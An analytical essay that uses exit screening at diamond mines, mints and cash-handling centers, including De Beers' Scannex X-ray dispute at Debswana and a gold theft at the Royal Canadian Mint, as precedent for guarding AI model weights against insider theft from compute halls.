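# Exit screening in diamond mines, mints and cash-handling centers as precedent for compute halls

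## How exit screening works where workers handle small valuables

Exit screening means checking people, and what they carry, for stolen items as they leave a controlled area. Diamond mines, mints and cash-handling centers (depots where staff count, sort and pack banknotes) rely on it because their employees work all day within reach of small things that are easy to sell. Some data centers also screen people on exit. Microsoft requires everyone leaving one of its server floors to go through full-body metal-detection screening. The concern in data centers is that someone could take a storage device, possibly with a copy of an AI model on it. Mines, mints and cash-handling centers have a much longer record of how such checks work and how they fail.

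None of these employers can keep workers away from the valuables. Someone has to clear blocked chutes in a diamond mine's recovery plant, where machines separate the diamonds from the last of the ore. Someone has to lift gold out of a mold or feed banknotes into a counting machine. A good rough stone or a few ounces of gold can be worth months of a worker's pay, and either will fit in a hand, a shoe or the body. Within a mine, the risk of theft is highest in the recovery plant, because earlier stages have already removed nearly all of the waste rock.

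The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) wrote its guidance on insider threats for nuclear sites, but the advantages it describes apply equally to insiders at a mine. Insiders have authorized access, some authority over others, and knowledge of the procedures, so they can pick the weakest target and the best moment. They do not always act alone or willingly. In Mining Weekly's *Scanners to combat diamond theft at Debswana mines*, a manager at Debswana, the joint venture of De Beers and the government of Botswana, described criminal syndicates that spend money to infiltrate the mines and coerce employees into working with them.

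### Five controls, in the order a worker meets them

The IAEA recommends several layers of control, so that an insider who gets past one must still get past the others. Mines, mints and cash centers usually have five: rules on what workers may bring in, clothing, observation and dual control during the work, a check at the exit, and a count afterwards.

Some mines restrict what workers may bring into a shift. At De Beers' Venetia mine in South Africa, according to Daily News' *Scannex to secure diamonds* (2014), employees may not enter the high-risk areas, labeled red and blue, with anything in their pockets, including coins. Since nobody then has a legitimate reason to carry metal or a hard object, anything detected at the exit needs explaining, and the screener does not have to tell a stolen item from a set of keys. Other rules cover tools. *Security measures and the combating of diamond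 theft* (Nek and Minnaar, 2022) quotes the policy of South Africa's Cullinan mine, which forbids sieves and other equipment for picking diamonds out of gravel. Such a ban can expose someone preparing a theft, but it does not stop a worker who sees a stone and picks it up by hand.

An employer can have staff leave their own clothes outside and put on work clothes without pockets, which removes the easiest hiding places and shortens the search at the end of the shift. These clothes also make a hand moving toward the body look odd to a colleague or on a camera, but that helps only if somebody is watching. They don't stop a person from hiding something inside the body. Nek and Minnaar found that plant security staff at Cullinan record glove changes in the same book as spillages and breakdowns, presumably because a glove touches the ore and then leaves the line.

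Observation therefore has to cover the work itself. The usual equipment is cameras and biometric door controls. Engineering News' *CCTV used to manage theft and safety on Botswana mine* describes a system that combines the two so that the mine can manage high-risk areas without physical barriers. At Cullinan, only authorized staff may sort diamond-bearing ground, and only in the sort house. Nobody may handle it in the open elsewhere without permission from the head of security. Security staff also log each blockage, spillage and broken seal in a database and look for trends. An entry does not necessarily indicate theft, but many entries record a moment when diamonds were within reach. If such moments keep happening on one shift, analysts can start investigating there.

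Sites combine observation with dual control, the rule that no one handles the valuables, or opens what holds them, without a second authorized person. Information security has the same rule for sensitive commands. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for protecting advanced AI models, reproduces the definition from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), under which two authorized people must approve an action before it can go ahead. Observation and dual control can reveal a theft as it happens and show who did it, while most other controls cannot do both. But a camera covers only what it points at, and a practiced hand movement may look innocent. Dual control also depends on the second person being willing to object. If the two agree to steal together, the rule helps them hide the theft, because the paperwork will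 show that both were present. This is collusion, which means cooperation between insiders, or between an insider and a screener, to defeat a control that assumes they act separately. NIST advises rotating the pairs so that a thief cannot count on having the same partner every time.

The exit check at the end of a shift usually has two stages. Everyone leaving, or a selected share of them, first goes through a quick check such as a walk-through metal detector. Anyone who sets it off is then searched more closely with a hand-held wand or a pat-down. Some mines went straight to the closer search. Engineering News' *Scanner radiation concerns nothing but ‘scare stories’* describes strip searches as a daily routine in Debswana's recovery plants, and the Botswana newspaper Mmegi reported that workers had to undress and were patted and touched, with queues at the exits after work. De Beers developed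 the Scannex, a low-dose full-body X-ray scanner, in the 1990s as an alternative.

An exit check finds the item and the person carrying it together, which a count cannot do. According to the IAEA, an insider who uses stealth rather than force might risk detection but probably not identification. An alarm at the exit identifies that person on the spot, so the check may deter people it would not reliably catch. However, it finds only what its method can sense. A metal detector does not respond to diamonds, and a pat-down does not find items hidden inside the body. Debswana told Mining Weekly that its physical searches had a low detection rate and that most diamonds stolen from its mines probably went undetected. The check also misses anything that leaves by another route, such as through a breach in the fence.

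The last control is reconciliation, which reveals shortages by comparing what went into a room or process with what came out. By then the worker may already be at home. How well it works depends on how well the employer knows what went in. A cash center can count every note in and out, so one missing note is a definite shortage. A mint weighs metal, and melting and machining lose a little of it, so the books need a tolerance. If normal losses vary by 500 grams a month, a theft of 100 grams would not stand out. The IAEA warns of this problem in nuclear accounting, where an insider may repeatedly remove amounts too small for the measurement system to detect, or falsify the records to cover the removals. Reconciliation works worst in a diamond mine, because nobody knows how many diamonds the ore held. Debswana conceded that it could not easily establish how many stones it had lost or what they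 were worth.

Published totals for diamond theft deserve caution. ITWeb Africa's *X-ray tech to curb theft at Botswana mines* reports 687 diamonds stolen in Botswana over 25 years. That number adds 589 stones from 1988 to 2001 to 98 recorded cases since 2005, so it mixes stones with cases and omits the years between. More importantly, it can include only thefts that somebody discovered. Even a good reconciliation shows only that something went missing between two counts, not who took it. Counting at the end of every shift at least narrows the suspects to the people on that shift.

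### The arithmetic of the exit check

Most of these controls are hard to put a number on. The exit check is easier, at least on paper. Let s be the share of leavers whom the screeners select for a search, and let q be the probability that a search finds the item if the person is carrying it. The detection probability d, the chance that the exit check catches one attempt to carry an item out, is then

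d = s × q

and the chance that a thief makes n trips without detection is

(1 − d)^n

If a site searches one in five people leaving (s = 0.2) and each search finds a carried item 90% of the time (q = 0.9), the chance of catching a thief on any one trip is d = sq = 0.18. The thief has an 82% chance of getting an item out on one trip, and about a 14% chance (0.82^10) of succeeding on all of ten trips.

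When s is the small factor, searching more people helps far more than searching them better. If the site buys a perfect search method, so that q = 1, the chance of ten clean trips falls only from 14% to about 11%. If it keeps the old method and searches two leavers in five, the chance falls to about 1%. The reverse holds for a site that searches everyone badly. With s = 1 and q = 0.1, the chance of ten clean trips is about 35%, which is worse than searching one person in five properly. Debswana complained of this second problem with its strip searches, though it published no estimate of q.

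NIST's control *PE-3(2): Physical Access Control* calls for checks at the perimeter for people taking out information or system components, but leaves the choice of s to each organization, which decides how extensive, frequent and random those checks are. A site can therefore comply with the control and still have a very low detection probability.

The formula is correct only under three assumptions, and a real thief has reason to attack each of them.

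One assumption is that each trip has the same chance of detection, whatever happened on earlier trips. In practice, a way of carrying the item that works once will probably work again. Suppose that searches always find the item on nine thieves in ten and never find it on the tenth, because of how each carries it. The average q is still 0.9, but the chance that a randomly chosen thief completes ten trips rises from 14% to about 20%, because the tenth thief gets through every time. Variation of this kind always makes the true chance of completing repeated trips higher than the formula's figure, so the formula tends to overstate how well the exit check works.

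Workers must also be unable to predict who will be searched. If they can, a thief carries nothing on the days when a search is coming, and the effective s drops to zero however many people the site searches. Debswana planned to make some of its scans dummies without letting workers know which, according to Daily News. Workers would therefore have to treat every scan as real. The dummies were meant to limit radiation exposure. Each employee would pass through the machine 200 times a year, and at 0.006 millisieverts a scan, the annual limit of 1 millisievert allows about 166 real scans, or an s of at most 0.83.

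Finally, the screener must be honest. If the screener looks away or is the thief, q is zero for that trip, however good the scanner is. This is probably the most fragile of the three assumptions, because the other workers see the screener every day and a syndicate can approach the screener like anyone else.

### Compute halls and model weights

A compute hall is the room in a data center that holds the servers and AI chips. The valuable inside it is a set of model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Whoever copies them can run the model. RAND (2024), a US research organization, cited training costs of a reported $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It put the cost of generating a thousand tokens (roughly 750 words) with existing weights at less than half a cent, and a thief would pay only that running cost. Weights for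 leading models run to terabytes, and IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* notes that nobody can memorize a file that large the way an engineer might memorize an idea. The weights have to leave over a network or on a device, and a few terabytes fit on one small drive.

The comparison with a mine or a mint comes from that second route, carrying data out by hand. Thiergart and colleagues propose a physical limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, with larger transfers moved on encrypted storage media. Limiting the network in this way would make screening at the exit more important. RAND's strictest security level also includes rules to stop even approved staff from taking large amounts of data out of the room, much as a recovery plant tries to stop its workers from taking diamonds.

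Reconciliation, one of the five controls, transfers badly to model weights because copying them leaves the original in place, so an inventory shows nothing missing. It can still be applied to hardware, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes counting AI chips by their unique identifiers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, so evidence on how well exit checks work against insiders has to come from industries where people have carried things out and courts have heard the cases.

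## X-ray scanning of workers at De Beers and Debswana diamond mines

Diamond companies at Kimberley, in what is now South Africa, were confining and searching their workers about a century before De Beers built the Scannex. From 1885 they moved African miners out of open barracks, where a man could go into town after his shift, and into closed compounds. *Kimberley's model compounds*, by the historian Rob Turrell, describes how a worker in a closed compound could not go into town until his contract ended, commonly after two or three months. He walked to the mine and back through enclosed passages. Fine wire mesh covered the large compounds so that nobody could throw a parcel of diamonds over the fence. By 1889 the companies held all of their roughly 10,000 African mineworkers in closed compounds.

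De Beers made its last check when a worker's contract ended. According to *De Beers compound c1886*, a page from the University of Edinburgh history project Whites Writing Whiteness, the company washed and searched departing workers, then held them for five days, long enough for any swallowed diamond to pass through the body. De Beers also employed convicts, and Turrell writes that it held them naked for those five days with leather gloves locked on their hands. A search at a gate takes minutes but misses swallowed stones, which De Beers found by confining people for five days.

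The searches after each day's work were brutal too. *The Very Soul Must Be Held in Bondage!* (de Azevedo and Vanneste) draws on a government commission of 1887 and an 1897 pamphlet by the South African activist Alice Kinloch. Searchers stripped black miners, inserted instruments into their bowels and gave them strong purgatives. Some miners went on strike over the instruments, but a compound manager told the commission that the strike "didn't stop the work". White employees were exempt from all of this. Their exemption also left a large security gap, since the mines employed about 1,700 white men on an average day in 1895, and Kinloch accused white people of inciting the miners to steal.

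Company managers said they introduced the compounds to prevent theft. Turrell accepts that the restrictions on convicts, together with rewards for stones they handed in, reduced theft, but he considers it too simple an explanation for the compounds as a whole. Underground mining needed a steady supply of experienced men, and a closed compound let the companies keep each man longer and hold other workers in reserve. A search regime can be useful to an employer for reasons that have little to do with theft, so an employer who cites theft to justify one should have to produce evidence. The compounds also killed workers, most often through pneumonia in the cold, overcrowded huts. Turrell puts the average death rate of African workers at the diamond mines at about 65 per thousand a year between 1897 and 1902.

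### From physical searches to Scannex

X-ray screening of mine workers was decades old when De Beers developed the Scannex in the early 1990s. In 1919, according to Gizmodo, a mine in Kimberley was using X-rays on black workers to look for diamonds that a strip search could not find. A Debswana manager told Daily News in 2014 that Namdeb, a De Beers joint venture in Namibia, had used low-dose X-rays for more than 40 years. The Scannex's main attraction was probably its dose, which was low enough for the same person to go through repeatedly.

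As at Kimberley, mines still used X-rays because physical searches do not reliably find stones inside the body. Debswana gave this reason in the Botswana Guardian's *Debswana installs radiation-emitting X-rays*, and told ITWeb Africa that X-rays were the only known method that could find such stones consistently. In the Botswana Guardian's *Debswana installs 10 Scannex machines*, one of the company's security managers said that 36% of recovered diamonds came from the rectum. Mining Weekly reported the same percentage as a share of the workers who smuggle, but Debswana could count only the stones it had found. Its searches were worst at finding stones inside the body, so the share of all smuggled stones hidden in the rectum was probably higher.

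Engineers at De Beers's diamond research laboratories saw that a fast, low-dose scan of the whole body would also help hospitals, which often need to find a patient's injuries quickly. Lodox Systems formed in 2002 to develop and sell a medical version, the Lodox Statscan. *Lodox Statscan proves to be invaluable in forensic medicine* (Knobel, Flash and Bowie, 2006) describes it as a machine for hospital trauma units. The Statscan images a patient from head to foot in 13 seconds. A conventional machine, which has to combine several separate X-rays, takes up to 30 minutes, according to Mining Weekly.

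### One scan, step by step

Scanning depends on rules that apply before the shift starts. Venetia bans workers from carrying anything into the high-risk areas, even coins, so an honest worker's scan should show only a body and work clothes.

At the end of the shift, the worker steps into a booth and stands still for about ten seconds while parts of the machine move past behind a safety guard. Under Debswana's plan, everyone would go through the booth, but some scans would be real and others dummies, so workers would not see who had been selected for a real scan.

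According to Knobel and colleagues, the Statscan moves a thin, fan-shaped beam of X-rays down the length of the body, and a detector made of cameras and optical fibers builds up a full-size picture. Because the beam exposes only one strip of the body at a time, few X-rays scatter from elsewhere in the body and blur the picture, which is one reason the dose can be low. The Scannex presumably works in much the same way.

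The X-ray beam has to pass through the worker to show stones inside the body, which were the ones De Beers most wanted to find. Olga German, in *Justification and authorization in relation to non-medical human imaging*, a set of slides from the IAEA's radiation protection unit, distinguishes such transmission scanners from backscatter scanners, which use reflected X-rays and show only objects on the body, such as those under clothing.

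Diamond is hard to detect even with a transmission scanner because it is made of carbon, a light element that absorbs X-rays weakly compared with metal. DebTech's *Advanced security imaging technology*, an article by the De Beers unit that makes the machine, claims that the system can distinguish diamond from the human body and that metal objects stand out very clearly. A storage drive contains metal, so it would probably be easier to see than a diamond. The software also de-emphasizes the body's features, both to make foreign objects easier to spot and to protect the dignity of the person being scanned.

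A screener then reads the image on a monitor, which can be well away from the booth. De Beers's head of security systems, Johan Boylan, told Daily News that the scan would not reveal the worker's identity. Anonymity protects privacy and makes it harder for a worker to arrange for a screener to pass a particular image. Debswana's project manager, Eunice Mpoloka, said that the machine removes the possibility of collusion. DebTech claims only that separating the monitor from the booth reduces the opportunity for it, which is more plausible because the screeners at the two locations could still collude.

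DebTech reports that De Beers's Namibian operations regularly reached 90 scans an hour on one machine, or one person every 40 seconds. The scan itself takes a quarter of that time, so moving people and reading images must take up most of it. Up to four monitors can share one scanner, and with all four in use at that rate, each screener would have at most 160 seconds per image. The probability that the search finds a carried item, q, depends on how well screeners stay attentive through hundreds of images of people who have taken nothing. DebTech gives no figure for how often they miss a stone.

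A screener who sees something odd can sharpen the image with enhancement tools, but security staff need a secondary search to recover the object and confirm what it is. The scanner still spares most workers a close search. Debswana told Mining Weekly that some employees caught under its older search methods were later prosecuted in magistrates' courts.

### How many scans the dose limit allows

The usual radiation dose limit for members of the public is 1 millisievert (mSv) a year. The millisievert is a unit of dose weighted for the harm the radiation can do. People who work with radiation may receive up to 20 mSv a year. The public limit applies to miners who are scanned, because the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP) treats security screening as public exposure.

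Debswana expected each employee to make 200 passes through the scanner a year. At the published dose of 0.006 mSv a scan, using X-rays on every pass would give a yearly dose of 1.2 mSv, 20% over the 1 mSv limit. The limit allows about 166 real scans, so at least 34 of the 200 passes would have to be dummies, without X-rays. The limit therefore forces random selection at this dose, but by a small margin. DebTech advertises up to 200 scans a year within the limit, which implies a dose of no more than 0.005 mSv each. At that dose, Debswana would need no dummies to stay within the limit.

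The result depends more on how often people leave. Botswana's Department of Environmental Affairs asked Debswana how many times a day it expected to scan employees in each area. A worker who leaves the high-risk area twice a shift, once for a meal and once to go home, makes about 400 passes a year. The table uses the formula from the previous section and assumes, for illustration only, that a real scan finds a carried stone 90% of the time.

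| Passes a year | Dose if every pass used X-rays | Largest share of real scans | Chance that one theft gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0.9 mSv | 100% | 10% |
| 200 | 1.2 mSv | 83% | 25% |
| 400 | 2.4 mSv | 41.5% | 63% |

Even in the last row, a worker who steals ten times has a less than 1% chance of getting through every time, provided that each attempt carries the same risk. The odds are much better for a worker who wants to take only one very good stone.

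The ICRP expects the operator of a justified scanner to optimize protection as well as stay under the dose limit, which in practice means keeping doses as low as is reasonable. A mine that uses its whole allowance of 166 scans should therefore be able to explain why. It could instead X-ray a worker on half of 200 passes, for a yearly dose of 0.6 mSv. If each scan still has the assumed 90% chance of detecting a theft, a thief would get through on a single trip 55% of the time and on ten trips in a row about once in 400 tries. The mine would give up some protection against single thefts in return for a yearly dose 40% below the full allowance.

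The screener at the booth should also not know or choose which scans are dummies, because a corrupt screener could then let a worker leave unscanned without having to ignore a suspicious image. The machine should choose at random instead. It should also spread the real scans over the year, because a worker who used up the yearly allowance by October would get only dummy scans until January.

### The dispute at Debswana

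Debswana wanted ten machines, four each at Jwaneng and Orapa and one each at Letlhakane and Damtshaa. Mining Weekly put the cost at 42.7 million rand. Two outside reviews in 2010 had given Debswana's mines a security score of 44%, the lowest in the De Beers group. De Beers was also moving its diamond trading from London to Gaborone, Botswana's capital, and Debswana warned in a public notice that the move could attract "sophisticated criminal syndicates", according to Southern Eye's *X-ray to catch Botswana gem thieves* (2015).

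Debswana needed approval from two regulators. The Radiation Protection Board gave conditional approval in June 2012. The project then needed environmental approval, partly because it involved new buildings at the exits, and Debswana submitted its impact assessment to the Department of Environmental Affairs in August 2013. The department's review group had members from the health and mining authorities, the radiation inspectorate, the University of Botswana's physics department and the Botswana Mine Workers Union. According to The Botswana Gazette's *Debswana goes ahead with Scannex despite BMWU's disapproval*, Debswana said that every technical member except the union wrote in support.

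The union objected mainly on health grounds. Its president, Jack Tlhagale, said that this kind of radiation could cause cancer and called the scanner a "deadly device". The union also argued that existing security was adequate. Dube (2014), in *Debswana introduces controversial scannex technology*, reported that unions also feared job losses, while a Debswana director promised more jobs because the machines would need more staff than the existing searches. The extra staff would also give a syndicate more screeners to approach.

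Academics from the University of Botswana, whom the union had engaged, asked what hardware and software would preserve workers' exposure records for as long as Botswana's rules require. Employers must keep the records until the worker is 75, and for at least 30 years after the work ends. The academics also asked why Debswana would exempt pregnant women and anyone under 16 if the dose was safe. The exemption is weaker evidence of danger than they suggested, because a fetus is more sensitive to radiation than an adult and a mine has little reason to expose one. It is harder to reconcile with a remark by John Johnston, a consultant who spoke on the company's media tour and told Engineering News that the risk to a fetus from medical X-rays was minimal. But a pregnant patient accepts that dose for her own health, while a pregnant miner would get no benefit from a scan, and Debswana offered such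 workers a different job.

Debswana responded to concerns about dose, dignity and queues. On dose, it cited the 1 mSv limit, a meter inside each machine that measures the X-rays used in every scan, and an independent company that would manage the dose records. Johnston said that De Beers's mines had recorded five million scans with no overexposure. That is a good record of staying under the limit, but it does not show whether scanned workers later fell ill, and the Department of Environmental Affairs objected that nobody had specifically studied the Scannex's safety. Johnston's claim that a scan gives a lower dose than airport scanners looks wrong, because the X-ray scanners some airports used on passengers gave only a small fraction of 0.006 mSv.

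The cancer risk can be roughly estimated by assuming, as radiation protection commonly does, that risk rises in proportion to dose, with about a 5% chance of a fatal cancer per sievert (1,000 mSv). One year at the limit would then add a lifetime risk of about 1 in 20,000, and 30 such years about 1 in 670. By this estimate, "deadly device" was a large exaggeration. But the union was right that the risk was not zero, and its members would bear that risk to protect diamonds they did not own. Debswana attributed the members' worries to "fear of the unknown", while the department called them genuine and justified.

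The dignity argument was stronger. In Mmegi's *Debswana undertakes review of Scannex X-ray machines*, the company contrasted the scanner with its existing strip searches and promised shorter queues after work and more time at home. Mpoloka added that a scanner would protect workers from blackmail. This argument has some merit, since a worker threatened by a syndicate could truthfully say that the scanner would find a stolen diamond. But workers had reason to doubt the company's concern for their privacy, because the Botswana Guardian reported that Debswana had already put surveillance cameras in employees' toilets.

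By 2014 Debswana had decided to go ahead without the union's agreement, although Mpoloka told Engineering News that discussions were still going on. Management said it had a duty to consult but was entitled to decide. It said it would install the machines once the Department of Environmental Affairs approved, but the approval did not come. Botswana Guardian's articles describe Debswana as still waiting for permission, despite headlines that it was installing the machines. Mining Weekly's *A premium should be placed on reputational risks to diamond sector* (2015), the clearest account of what physically existed, reports that DebTech had built the scanners but would not deliver them until the department gave its final approval.

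The project was still stalled when Mmegi published *Gov't stalls use of scanners at Debswana Mines*. In that article, the general manager of Orapa, Letlhakane and Damtshaa said the company had meant to introduce Scannex more than five years earlier and still had regulatory requirements to meet. No later public report seems to show the ten machines in use, and as of October 2026 it is unclear what happened to them. The company's 2025 account of its security standards, published in Botswana Guardian's *Debswana to renew its global security ISO certification*, stresses respect for human rights and does not mention X-ray scanning.

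### Theft figures and the missing comparison

Debswana's scoping report, an early document in the environmental review, gave the total of 687 diamonds stolen in 25 years that the previous section examined. The company later gave a count of 673 diamonds between 1988 and 2011. If 589 of those date from the years up to 2001, only 84 remain for the next ten years, and the rate falls from 42 stones a year to about 8. The Department of Environmental Affairs also noticed an apparent decline and asked whether it meant the existing security was working.

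The numbers are not enough to answer that, partly because they do not fit together well. Debswana also recorded 98 cases of illicit diamond dealing between 2005 and early 2012, which is more than the 84 stones that the other count leaves for 2002 to 2011. Either many cases involved no recovered stone, or the two counts measure different things.

Even better records would not show whether theft had fallen, because the number of thefts found also depends on the share that security detects. If workers stole 210 diamonds every year, and security found 20% of them in the 1990s but 4% in the 2000s, the yearly count would fall from 42 to about 8 with no fall in theft. According to the public notice that Mmegi quoted, court cases had confirmed that theft was happening, but Debswana did not know what share of it security detected. The figures therefore could not support either the company's case for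 a scanner or the union's case against one.

An effective scanner would make the count even harder to interpret. In a hypothetical mine, workers try to steal 200 stones a year and searches find 8. The mine then installs a scanner that detects 70% of the stones people carry, and three-quarters of the thieves give up. The scanner finds 35 of the remaining 50 stones. Recorded thefts have more than quadrupled, from 8 to 35, even though losses have fallen from 192 stones to 15.

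De Beers had used Scannex for about 20 years by 2014 and was well placed to publish better evidence. The Botswana Gazette reported that on the press tour of Venetia that July, Boylan could not provide complete statistics on the machine's effect before and after its introduction. Dube found that the mine had no figures readily available even for the thefts it had detected. One account of the tour mentions a few detected cases, and the other mentions a lot of diamonds. Either would show that the scanner can catch people, but there appears to be no published evidence that it reduced the amount stolen.

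A mine could collect such evidence in two ways. It could send staff through the booth with test stones, without warning the screeners, to estimate the share that the scanner finds. It could also compare the diamonds recovered per ton of similar ore before and after installation. The second test would be noisy because the diamond content of ore varies, but over several years and several mines it might detect a large effect. De Beers may have run both tests privately, though if the results were good, it is hard to see why it did not present them in a dispute that had lasted for years.

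### The IAEA's rule on imaging people to detect theft

Debswana said that Botswana's standards drew on those of the ICRP and the IAEA, but the IAEA's rules are much less favorable to the scanner than that suggests. The main document is *General Safety Requirements Part 3*, which the IAEA published in 2014 with the support of seven other international organizations. Many countries base their own regulations on it, and it is still the working standard. Tokai University's *Radiation Protection and Safety of Radiation Sources* (2025), from a training course in Tokyo, presents it as the key document for regulating radiation sources.

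Under this standard, any use of radiation on people must be justified, meaning that it does more good than harm overall. The operator must also optimize protection and keep doses under the limit. Debswana argued almost entirely about the dose limit, but theft detection fails the justification requirement. The IAEA's *Non-medical human imaging*, a leaflet about the standard, states that imaging people to detect theft is "always deemed not to be justified". German's slides also list it as an unjustified practice, along with X-rays taken as art or for publicity. A low dose does not make an unjustified practice acceptable, and the ICRP advises that nobody should carry out screening that is not justified.

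The two IAEA summaries leave some doubt about whether imaging people to detect theft could ever be allowed as an exception. The leaflet says that most imaging for non-medical purposes is "normally" unjustified, though a government may consider it in exceptional circumstances, but that imaging to detect theft is "always" unjustified. German lists theft detection among several practices and then adds, apparently about all of them, that a government considering whether they are justified must follow a further requirement. It would have to weigh the benefits and harms of imaging people against those of not doing so, along with legal and ethical issues, the effectiveness of the method and the resources needed to run it safely.

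Even if Botswana could make an exception, Debswana would have had trouble showing that scanning worked, because De Beers had no before-and-after figures. It would have had a stronger case on the harm of not scanning, since the alternative was a daily strip search. German also notes that people must be told they can ask for an inspection without radiation where one is available. For a miner at Debswana, that would presumably have been the strip search, a poor alternative to the scan.

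In practice, diamond-mining countries have allowed the scans. By 2014, De Beers's mines in South Africa and Namibia had used Scannex for about two decades, and Boylan told Daily News that operators needed a license. Botswana's radiation authority gave conditional approval two years before the IAEA published the 2014 standard, but the environmental review held the project up. The IAEA acknowledges in a leaflet that imaging to detect theft is "still widely used" at gemstone mines, and gives one argument in favor, that scanning makes it harder for criminals to coerce employees into stealing.

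Botswana's environmental officials also pointed out that Canada and the European Union used only scanners without X-rays. Airports can rely on these scanners because they mostly look for weapons under clothing. The scanners do not show the inside of the body, so a mine that used them would miss diamonds hidden there. Dube reported that De Beers's mines in Canada were strip-searching workers instead.

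The IAEA objects to the purpose of the scan, so its objection would also apply to a data-center operator that wanted to X-ray its technicians for stolen drives. The operator might argue that stolen model weights threaten national security, but according to German's slides, only governments can justify scanning for that purpose.

### Automated recovery at Jwaneng

A mine can also try to keep workers from touching the diamonds. The usual example is Jwaneng's main recovery complex, known as the Aquarium, where machines extract the diamonds in a Completely Automated Recovery Plant and sort them in a Fully Integrated Sort House. Where this works, an employer has far fewer people to search and no reason to expose any of them to radiation.

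Some of the newer machines X-ray the ore instead of the worker. An X-ray transmission sorter measures how strongly each piece of ore absorbs the beam and ejects pieces whose absorption matches diamond. Mining Weekly's *DebTech Ore Sorters For Jwaneng Large Diamond Plant* describes sorters that DebTech delivered to Jwaneng in January 2018 for a pilot plant that removes diamonds larger than 25 millimeters before the ore reaches the second crusher. The Botswana Gazette's *LDPP successfully recovers large stones* reports that the plant did find such stones. The project aimed to learn how often large diamonds occur, what they are worth and how well the plant runs. Its results are not evidence on security because it did not set out to study or prevent theft.

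TOMRA, which makes a competing sorter, does claim a security benefit. SubSahara Mining reports that TOMRA's machines can replace up to seven recovery stages and need no manual handling. The reasoning is plausible, because workers may have to open equipment with diamonds inside at each stage. But this is a manufacturer's claim with no theft figures to support it, and there appear to be none for Jwaneng's main plant either.

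Debswana evidently did not think automation was enough, since it wanted four of its ten scanners for Jwaneng, as many as for Orapa. Boylan explained why on the Venetia tour. De Beers already had cameras, controlled access and hands-off processing, he said, but there were still opportunities for theft, mainly because operational failures gave people access to diamond-bearing material and because security employees colluded with plant workers. Even a sealed machine has to be opened when it jams, leaks or needs repair, and the only witness may be a guard who is in on the theft.

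## Gold carried past the detectors at the Royal Canadian Mint

Metal detectors respond to gold but not to diamonds, so a mint can screen its workers without X-rays and should have an easier job than a diamond mine. The Royal Canadian Mint in Ottawa had an archway detector at the exit from its secure area, and in the winter of 2014–15 it went off 28 times as refinery operator Leston Lawrence left work. Guards searched him after each alarm, found nothing and let him go. On November 9, 2016, Justice Peter Doody of the Ontario Court of Justice convicted him of stealing 22 pieces of gold worth C$165,451.14.

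The archway detected the gold, but the gold still got out because the guards' second search could not find it and nobody at the Mint looked for a pattern in the alarms.

### Samples from molten gold

Lawrence joined the Mint in July 2008 and, according to Daily Hive (2017), was an operator and acting refiner there until March 2015. The Mint bought reclaimed gold and purified it in its own refinery. Canada Breaking News' *Royal Canadian Mint employee convicted of theft after smuggling out $162K* (2016) reports that he melted the raw batches and ran a chlorination process to remove impurities. To test a batch, an operator scooped out some of the liquid gold with a custom-made spoon and let it cool into a puck, a small cylinder about as wide as a golf ball. Reports put the weight of a puck at 210 or 220 grams.

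Pucks, which the Mint made only to test purity, were better suited to theft than most of the products it sold. They were nearly pure gold and unmarked, whereas a finished coin has a design that shows where it came from. Operators also made pucks routinely, so a worker holding one did not look out of place.

*Canadian Mint employee accused of smuggling $180K of gold in his rectum* (Egan, 2016) reports that Lawrence's lawyer, Gary Barnes, told the court that gold was "left sitting around in open buckets" and called the Mint's security "appalling". Barnes had an interest in making the Mint look careless, but Justice Doody's description of the refinery was nearly as critical. He noted that the large section where Lawrence worked had one video camera, and that staff often worked alone and out of its view.

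The refinery had very little of the observation and dual control used in a diamond mine's sort house. A rule that two people handle every sample would have forced Lawrence to find an accomplice or steal in front of a witness. A written count might also have worked. Each dip of the spoon made one puck, so operators could have logged every dip and weighed every puck back into the stock after testing. The count would then have shown a missing puck as a definite shortage, as it does with a missing banknote.

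The locker room had no cameras either, according to Time. Employers have good reason to keep cameras out of rooms where people undress, and Debswana's cameras in employees' toilets show how bad filming in private spaces can look. But if a site leaves a room unwatched for privacy, it needs to account for the valuables before workers reach that room. At the Mint, the exit check was the only control left after the locker room.

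### Alarms that ended in release

Everyone who worked in the secure area, about 1,000 people, had to leave through the archway. If a worker set it off, a guard passed a hand-held wand over the worker's body. The wand found nothing each time Lawrence was checked, although Canada Breaking News reports that his archway readings were often as high as a concealed knife would give.

Justice Doody accepted the prosecution's theory that Lawrence had hidden the pucks inside his body. meadowlakeNOW's *Mint employee who hid stolen gold in his rectum convicted of theft* (2016) reports that tests showed the Mint's wands were not sensitive enough to detect metal there. CTV Ottawa's *Mint gold smuggler gets 30-month sentence* (2017) refers to pat-downs by guards, which would also have missed the gold. No account of the trial suggests that a guard was dishonest, whereas at the US Mint in Philadelphia the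 thief was a mint police officer. The guards in Ottawa seem to have followed the procedure, which let a worker go if the wand did not sound.

In a two-stage check, the first stage has to be quick and sensitive, so it will react to many harmless things, such as a belt buckle. The second stage has to find what caused the alarm, so it must be able to detect everything that sets off the first. The Mint's check did not meet this requirement, because its wand was less sensitive than its archway.

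The formula for detection probability shows how much this matters. Everyone at the Mint went through the archway, so the share of people screened was 1. Let a be the chance that the archway reacts to a hidden puck, and r the chance that the secondary search then finds it. The detection probability is

d = a × r

If the archway reacts 90% of the time and the wand finds 5% of the pucks that set it off, the chance of detection per trip, d, is 0.045, and a thief has about a 36% chance of making 22 trips without being caught. A perfect archway would reduce that only to 32%. Keeping the old archway but using a secondary search that worked half the time would reduce it to about two in a million. These values are illustrative, but a mint in this position would waste its money on a better archway.

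Lawrence's real odds were probably even better, because the wand did not miss his gold at random. As far as the tests showed, it could not detect metal hidden that way at all, which made him like the tenth thief in the earlier example.

A clear wand search was also much weaker evidence of innocence than the guards assumed. Finding nothing is evidence of innocence only to the extent that the search would have found the item on a guilty person. If the wand cannot detect gold inside the body, it will not alert on a thief who carries gold there, and the suspicion that the archway raised should remain. The Mint's procedure treated a clear search as if it meant that the person had no gold.

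A better rule would be to close an alarm only when the screener has found its cause. The simplest next step is to send the worker through the archway again without belt, shoes or anything else metallic. If the archway gives the same high reading, there is still metal on or in the person. A low-dose body X-ray could then show where, though it would expose the worker to radiation and go against the IAEA's position on imaging people to detect theft.

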